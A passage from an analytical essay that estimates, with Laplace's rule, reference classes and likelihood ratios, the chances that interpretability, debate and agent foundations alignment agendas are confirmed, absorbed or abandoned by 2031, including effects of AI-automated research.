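| Founders and funders | Poor | MIRI's leaders lost hope of results in time, and the team lost its home |

The lack of tests is less alarming in a theory than it would be in a drug or a training method, because a theory may have nothing to be tested on for decades. Shannon described ideal chess play in 1950, and no computer beat a reigning world champion in a match until 1997. But the same excuse can be made for a worthless theory, so patience alone isn't enough to distinguish it from a good one.

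Narrowed goals are also hard to interpret, because mathematicians normally begin with a simple case. Barasz and colleagues' two-player game could be a first step toward a theory of cooperation, or it could be the equivalent of Carnap's urn. Hilbert's program showed that a steady supply of theorems doesn't settle which it is. Better evidence comes from people with no stake in the agenda choosing to use its concepts for their own problems. By that standard, the Google paper is the agenda's best news in several years, though it is still one theory building on another.

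These signs favor absorption into other fields. Game theorists and researchers who train groups of AI agents can use the results on cooperation and self-prediction without accepting that a theory of agency must come before safe AI. Work on the original aim could easily go dormant, because only a few people pursue it, some with insecure funding, and a handful of job changes could nearly end it. But the proofs would remain valid, and AI systems that prove theorems may make it much easier for someone to resume the work.

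The theory could have a more modest success long before anyone knows whether developers need it to build safe systems. It could correctly predict something about real models that ordinary game theory gets wrong. For example, Meulemans and colleagues' theory suggests that AI agents should cooperate more in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma the more alike they are. Researchers could pair a model with an exact copy, a slightly retrained version and an unrelated model, and tell each player truthfully which opponent it faces. Cooperation with every opponent would prove little, since models may have learned from human writing that cooperating is nice. But if cooperation fell steadily as the opponents became less similar to the model, including in games unlike any in the training data, the theory would have passed its first real test.

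## From past rates to probabilities for the three agendas

Nobody can check a forecast that lacks a date and a definition of success. The forecasts below run to December 31, 2031, about five years away. Interpretability gets two of them, one for each of its aims. Each agenda counts as confirmed if the following has happened by then:

- Interpretability, ambitious aim: researchers have explained nearly all the behavior of a model at least as large as GPT-1. The explanation still works when they replace everything outside it with average values.
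- Interpretability, modest aim: at least two leading developers use tools that read or change activations in their audits before release. Outsiders have also run a blind comparison in which auditors with these tools found clearly more problems than auditors who saw only the model's outputs.
- Debate: a developer trains or checks a released model through exchanges in which each side speaks at least twice. A published test shows that this works better than a single critic on questions the judge could not have settled alone.
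- Agent foundations: a developer's published safety argument for a deployed system relies on a result from the agenda, and independent reviewers agree that the argument fails without it.

The definition for debate excludes a critic that comments only once, and the probability would be much higher if such critics counted. The definition for agent foundations is looser than the agenda's central claim, which no event by 2031 could settle.

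An unconfirmed agenda counts as live in 2031 if at least five researchers publish work toward its original aim that year and nobody has refuted it. Dissolved and dormant agendas share a row in the forecast because they will look the same.

### Laplace's rule

Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. Dividing successes by trials gives 100% after only three sunrises, which is plainly too confident. Laplace instead assumed that, before the first sunrise, every possible value of the underlying chance was equally likely. Averaging over those values after each observation gives a simple formula:

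chance of success next time = (successes + 1) ÷ (trials + 2)

After three sunrises the answer is 4/5, and before any it is 1/2.

Of the 101 promising medical discoveries from around 1980, five led to a licensed treatment. By Laplace's rule of succession, the next discovery of the same kind has a 6/103 chance, or about 6%, which is odds of 6 to 97. A sign with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises the odds to 18 to 97, which is a chance of 18/115, or about 16%.

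The rule extends to more than two outcomes:

chance of an outcome = (times it occurred + 1) ÷ (cases + number of possible outcomes)

The 20 alignment agendas from 2022 had five possible labels. Twelve were still live, four absorbed, two confirmed, two dissolved and none refuted. The formula gives 13/25 (52%) for live, 5/25 (20%) for absorbed, 3/25 (12%) each for confirmed and dissolved, and 1/25 (4%) for refuted. These probabilities depend slightly on how many labels the forecaster uses. With only two, "confirmed" and "not confirmed", the chance of confirmation is 3/22 (14%) rather than 12%.

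### A less optimistic starting point

Laplace's rule gives every project a 50% chance of success before there is any data. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) showed how badly this can go wrong when estimating when researchers will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that can do virtually any mental task as well and as cheaply as a person. If each year since 1956 counts as a failed trial, the rule gives a 20% chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036. But *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (Epoch AI, 2022) points out that the same rule, applied in 1956, would have given a 91% chance of AGI within ten years.

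Davidson's remedy is to choose the imaginary observations more carefully:

chance of success next time = (virtual successes + real successes) ÷ (virtual trials + real trials)

Laplace's rule is the special case with one virtual success in two virtual trials. Davidson preferred one success in about 300 trials, after considering how often serious research fields achieve ambitious goals in a given year. This reduces the chance of AGI by 2036 from 20% to 4%. Davidson combined several versions of the calculation to get a central estimate of 8%. Other inputs that seemed plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

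The method deliberately ignores direct evidence of how close researchers are to the goal. That omission matters a great deal for AGI, which many AI developers now expect well before 2036. A number like this is a starting point, and Davidson presented it as one.

The medical record can supply the virtual observations for alignment agendas. Adding one virtual success in 20 trials to the two real confirmations among 20 agendas gives 3/40, or 7.5%, compared with 14% from Laplace's rule on the same data. The choice between the two methods hardly matters with 101 real cases, but with 20 it nearly halves the estimate.

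### Choosing a reference class

The larger problem is deciding which past cases to count. For each of several possible sets of cases, the table uses Laplace's rule to calculate a probability, then updates it on the same favorable sign, with a likelihood ratio of 3.

| Past cases | Successes | Laplace's rule | With the favorable sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical discoveries in extensive use | 1 of 101 | 2% | 6% |
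| Medical discoveries with a license | 5 of 101 | 6% | 16% |
| 2022 agendas, strict count | 0 of 20 | 5% | 13% |
| 2022 agendas, labels as given earlier | 2 of 20 | 14% | 32% |
| 2022 agendas, generous count | 3 of 20 | 18% | 40% |
| Ideas sampled from scientific reference books | 32 of 40 | 79% | 92% |

The method gives answers from 6% to 92%, so a skeptic could say it isn't really a method. The bottom row is easy to discard, because reference books mostly list ideas that have already succeeded. The other rows still range from 6% to 40%, and no statistical formula can determine which one to use. Davidson acknowledges that choosing reference classes for AGI took "highly subjective judgments" and that other people would get different results.

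The table at least shows where the disagreement comes from. The strict count of alignment agendas gives nearly the same answer as the licensed medical discoveries. Most of the remaining spread comes from disputes over whether training on human feedback, tests for dangerous abilities and monitoring of written reasoning count as confirmed. Two people who disagree about the forecast can therefore discuss those three cases instead of whether AI resembles medicine.

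Davidson gives each rival starting point a weight and updates the weights on the evidence. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true confirmation rate is either 5% or 15% and gives them equal weight. Two confirmations in 20 agendas are about 1.2 times as likely at 15% as at 5%, so the weight on 5% falls only to 45%. No confirmations in 20 would be about nine times as likely at 5% as at 15%, so the weight on 5% would rise to 90%. Twenty agendas are therefore too few to settle which rate is right unless people agree on which agendas count as confirmed.

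The choice of reference class also doesn't affect the order of the agendas, since they all start from the same base rate. A forecaster who doubts every percentage below could still use the ranking.

### Converting the counts to five years

Of the medical discoveries, 6% led to licenses within about 20 years. At a steady rate, that would be about 1.5% in five years, which is probably too low for software because software needs no license.

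The alignment cohort gives a higher figure. Excluding human feedback, 7 of 19 agendas stopped being live in a little over three years, a pace that would end half of them within five years. Of the seven, four were absorbed, two dissolved and one was confirmed. Laplace's rule for several outcomes gives shares of 5/11 for absorption, 3/11 for dissolution, 2/11 for confirmation and 1/11 for refutation. Since only half the agendas would end within five years, halving each share gives probabilities of about 23%, 14%, 9% and 5%, respectively.

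The starting chance of confirmation by 2031 is therefore between 1.5% and 9%, and the forecasts use 5%. The 9% comes from the alignment agendas, which are the closer comparison, but it depends on the disputed label of one case, tests for dangerous abilities.

### Combining the five signals

Multiplying the likelihood ratios of all five signals would give forecasts that are far too confident. Suppose each signal is favorable, with a ratio of 2. The product of the ratios is 32, which would raise a 5% chance to 63%. But if all five signals came from one underlying fact, such as a single impressive result that drew in new groups and funders, the correct combined ratio would be 2, and the chance would be under 10%.

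Most real cases are in between. In an invented example, new groups join 60% of the programs that are eventually confirmed and 20% of the others, so their arrival has a ratio of 3. The same percentages get generous funding, so funding also has a ratio of 3. But funders favor programs that new groups have joined. Among those programs, 80% of the confirmed ones get generous funding, as do 60% of the others. Both signs therefore appear in 48% of confirmed programs (0.6 × 0.8) and 12% of the others (0.2 × 0.6), which gives a combined ratio of 4, rather than the 9 that multiplying the separate ratios would give.

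Nobody has measured how the signals overlap in alignment research, so a cautious forecaster can group them into two bodies of evidence. Advance predictions, narrowed goals and tests on the real task together show how well the agenda works. The agenda's spread and the behavior of its founders and funders show what people think of it. This second body of evidence should count for little, because people's opinions of an agenda partly reflect its results, which the forecaster has already considered.

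The ratios used here follow from the scores in the earlier sections, but the numbers themselves are judgments:

- For interpretability's modest aim, the ratio is 12. Developers already use the tools before releases, which is a little like a drug that has passed Phase III, where the measured ratio was 11. Odds of 1 to 19 become 12 to 19, or 39%. A different calculation gives much the same answer. If there is an 80% chance that two developers still use the tools in 2031 and a 50% chance that outsiders run the blind comparison and the tools win it, the chance of both is 40%.
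- Debate gets a ratio of 2, which raises its chance to about 10%. It beat a standard method in a large training run, but most of the known benefit comes from the first critique, and the definition requires more than that.
- The ambitious aim of interpretability gets two-thirds, for a chance of about 3%. Explanations have become simpler, but every technique still fails the strictest tests, and a leading team has left for technical reasons.
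- For agent foundations the ratio is one-fifth, and the chance about 1%. A developer would have to depend on the theory within five years, and none is known to have tried it on a safety task.

### The forecasts

| Input | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed medical discoveries | 5 of 101 in about 20 years | Measured |
| 2022 agendas that stopped being live | 7 of 19 in a little over three years | Counted, but the labels are judgments |
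| Starting chance of confirmation by 2031 | 5% (1.5% to 9%) | Judgment, between two rates based on the counts |
| Likelihood ratios for the four aims | 12, 2, 2/3 and 1/5 | Judgment |
| Chances of the other fates | See below | Judgment, starting from the 2022 agendas |

In the next table, each central estimate is followed by a range in parentheses. For confirmation, the low end starts from 1.5% and halves the likelihood ratio, and the high end starts from 9% and doubles it. The ranges for the other fates are rougher guesses.

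| Status at the end of 2031 | Past agendas over five years | Interpretability, ambitious | Interpretability, modest | Debate | Agent foundations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 9% | 3% (under 1–12) | 40% (8–70) | 10% (2–28) | 1% (under 1–4) |
| Refuted | 5% | 2% (under 1–5) | 6% (2–15) | 4% (1–10) | 2% (under 1–5) |
| Absorbed | 23% | 32% (15–50) | 15% (5–30) | 35% (20–55) | 25% (10–45) |
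| Dissolved or dormant | 14% | 13% (5–25) | 4% (1–10) | 6% (2–15) | 22% (10–40) |
| Live | 50% | 50% (30–70) | 35% (15–60) | 45% (25–65) | 50% (30–70) |

The central estimates for each agenda add up to 100%, while the column for past agendas is slightly over because of rounding.

Debate, agent foundations and the ambitious aim of interpretability all seem most likely to be absorbed eventually. The table still gives "live" a higher probability than absorption for all three, because five years is a short time and five determined researchers are enough to keep an agenda live.

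Agent foundations has the highest risk of dissolving or going dormant because so few people work on it. Debate is a little easier to refute than agent foundations because its mathematics is precise. Good blind comparisons would refute the modest aim of interpretability if they found no benefit from access to activations.

The range for the modest aim is wide, from 8% to 70%, because nobody has measured the likelihood ratio and the base rate rests on a few disputed cases. Narrowing it would require better data, and the blind comparison would supply the most.

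### Forecasts that change the outcome

A low forecast can be self-fulfilling. If funders read that agent foundations has a 1% chance of confirmation and stop paying for it, the few people who work on it will find other jobs, and the forecast will look accurate in 2031.

Part of the reply is that money affects some rows of the table much more than others. Without funding, the chance that agent foundations dissolves or goes dormant might rise from 22% to 40%. But a forecast can't determine the result of a blind audit or produce an impossibility proof. This problem most affects the prediction that an agenda will fade away, which is also the most common way for promising work to fail. A careful forecaster would therefore publish two probabilities for that outcome, one assuming current funding and one assuming a cut.

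Funders should also rank agendas by how much an extra grant would raise their chance of success and how much success would be worth, rather than by that chance alone. Suppose a $1 million grant would raise debate's chance of confirmation from 10% to 11%, or that of agent foundations from 1% to 1.2%. The grant to agent foundations would add one-fifth as much probability, so it is the better choice if success there would be worth more than five times as much as success in debate. Laudan's distinction between accepting a program and pursuing it allows for funding the agenda that is less likely to succeed.

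Publishing a forecast can also make it wrong. A debate researcher who learns that the agenda lacks a good comparison between debate and a single critic may run one. It would be fine for the forecast to be wrong for that reason.

### AI that does the research

All the base rates come from a time when people did nearly all the research, which is no longer true at the leading companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

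METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a speedup of 1.9 times on the main benchmark, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

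The figure is best treated as rough. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that other ways to analyze the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so other researchers can't examine it.

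Mathematics has changed even faster. In October 2026 OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems and published solutions or progress on 372 of them. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 63% of the 372 as complete solutions, or about 6% of the problems posed. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and repaired 14 others. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most results came from one prompt to one AI agent. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. Agent foundations and the theory of debate both contain open mathematical problems, such as how long FairBot's proof search must be before two copies cooperate.

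Faster research can help or hurt an agenda's chances, depending on which outcomes it hastens. It exposes flaws sooner, and 78 of OpenAI's 372 results were counterexamples. It also speeds up work on rival methods that might replace the agenda.

In a simple model, an agenda has some chance per year of being confirmed and some chance of ending in another way. Let the yearly rates be 2% and 12%, which together leave half of all agendas live after five years. The share confirmed within t years is

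confirmed by year t = a ÷ (a + b) × (1 − e^(−(a + b)t))

where a is the rate of confirmation and b is the rate of all other endings. The first factor is the share that is ever confirmed, and the second is the share that has ended by year t. The table shows what happens when AI doubles one rate or both.

| What AI doubles | Confirmed in five years | Ended otherwise | Still live | Ever confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
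| Neither rate | 7% | 43% | 50% | 14% |
| Both rates | 11% | 65% | 25% | 14% |
| Only confirmation | 14% | 41% | 45% | 25% |
| Only other endings | 6% | 67% | 27% | 8% |

If AI doubles both rates, the five-year chance of confirmation rises by half, but the agenda's long-run prospects don't improve. Davidson faced the same question when deciding what to count as a trial. Counting growth in researchers' effort instead of calendar years raised the central estimate for AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8%, because effort was growing quickly.

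The evidence so far suggests that AI is much better at carrying out experiments than at choosing them. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its model Claude can match or beat skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in its judgment about which goals to pursue. The gap may be closing. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. It matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

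Even with very fast experiments, a project's overall speedup is limited by its slower parts. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and becomes four times as fast, the whole job takes 62.5% as long, a speedup of 1.6. If coding becomes instantaneous, the speedup is still only 2. One reader of a post on this subject by METR's Thomas Kwa describes the effect in product development, where a team now tests ideas faster but finds good ones about as often as before.

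Researchers disagree about how much these bottlenecks matter. Anthropic estimated that overall progress would double only if AI raised its staff's productivity about ten times as much as the company had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that this is far too pessimistic and guesses that speeding up the staff's work about fivefold would be enough. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown research center CSET, concludes that existing evidence is not enough to forecast where automated AI research is heading.

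In the most relevant experiment, which used an alignment problem, Anthropic measured how much of the performance gap between a weak model and a strong one researchers could recover. Two people recovered 23% in about a week. Claude-powered agents recovered 97% over 800 hours of combined computing time, after people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. But according to a summary by Winsome Marketing, a company that writes about AI for businesses, the result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size that companies deploy. Animal studies have the same weakness, since their results may not hold in people, and AI agents can now produce enormous numbers of similarly preliminary results.

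For agent foundations, AI could soon prove many of the theorems people have asked for. This would remove a bottleneck, but perhaps not the main one, which is finding definitions that apply to real systems. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects mathematicians to find many uses for the new ideas in the October results if and when they understand them, unless people leave the understanding to AI as well. It would be strange to do that with an alignment theory, because people would then be trusting a machine on the basis of a theory that nobody understands.

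Faster progress also makes an agenda's goal harder to reach. An auditing tool that works on today's models has to work on much stronger ones by 2031, and if AI doubles the speed of capabilities research, those models will be even stronger than past trends suggest. The forecasts assume that this roughly cancels the benefit of faster alignment research, so they don't raise the chances of confirmation to account for AI. This could easily be wrong in either direction. The estimates for "live" are more likely to be too high than too low, because agendas will probably reach every kind of ending sooner. If both rates doubled for debate, its chance of still being live would fall from 45% to about 20%, and its chance of confirmation would rise from 10% to about 15%.

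### How well experts, markets and models predict research

Experts' forecasts have been better than chance, but not by enough for a funder to use them in place of a base rate.

The largest body of evidence comes from grant reviews. *Big names or big ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015) examined more than 130,000 grants funded by the US National Institutes of Health. Projects whose review scores were one standard deviation worse produced about 7% fewer papers and 15% fewer citations. But in 2016, Ferric Fang and colleagues reanalyzed only the best-scoring fifth of proposals, where most funding decisions are now made, and found that the scores were poor at telling productive projects from unproductive ones. Alignment funders face a similar problem, because the agendas they seriously consider have already passed several rounds of informal review.

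Prediction markets do better on the narrower question of whether a published finding will hold up when another team repeats the study. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon et al., 2021) combined four projects in which psychologists and economists let researchers bet on this, covering 103 findings. About half held up, and the markets were right 73% of the time. If they were equally accurate for findings that held up and findings that didn't, a favorable market price had a likelihood ratio of 0.73 ÷ 0.27, or 2.7. A favorable price from an equally accurate market would raise an alignment agenda's probability of success from a 5% base rate to 12%, which is a noticeable change but still leaves success unlikely.

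Language models have begun to beat experts at short-range predictions. Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues (2024) showed human experts and models two versions of a neuroscience abstract, one with the real result and one with an altered result. The models picked the real one 81% of the time and the experts 63%. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested something closer to judging an agenda. Forecasters had to say which of two ideas for improving an AI system would score better on a set of benchmarks. On a sample of problems about language, a specially trained model was right 64% of the time and experts 49%, which is about chance.

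These tests all involve questions that researchers could answer within months. Nobody has comparable data on predictions of a whole research program's fate over five or ten years. Specialists who read the 1970s literature on neural networks would probably have predicted the field's future badly, although they knew far more than any outsider.

Surveys of alignment researchers offer little direct help. In a 2024 survey by the company AE Studio, most respondents did not think current research was on track to solve alignment before AGI arrives. This is compatible with low numbers in the "confirmed" row, but it concerns the field as a whole. In a more detailed 2025 survey by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, 53 specialists rated the importance and tractability of 105 research areas, but an area can be important and tractable without any particular agenda succeeding.

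No published survey appears to have collected researchers' probabilities that interpretability, debate or agent foundations will be confirmed by a given date. Such a survey would be cheap to run. Researchers could receive the four definitions above, give a probability for each, and state which agenda they work on. By 2032, the organizers could score the answers against the base rates and measure how much more optimistic researchers were about their own agenda than about the others.
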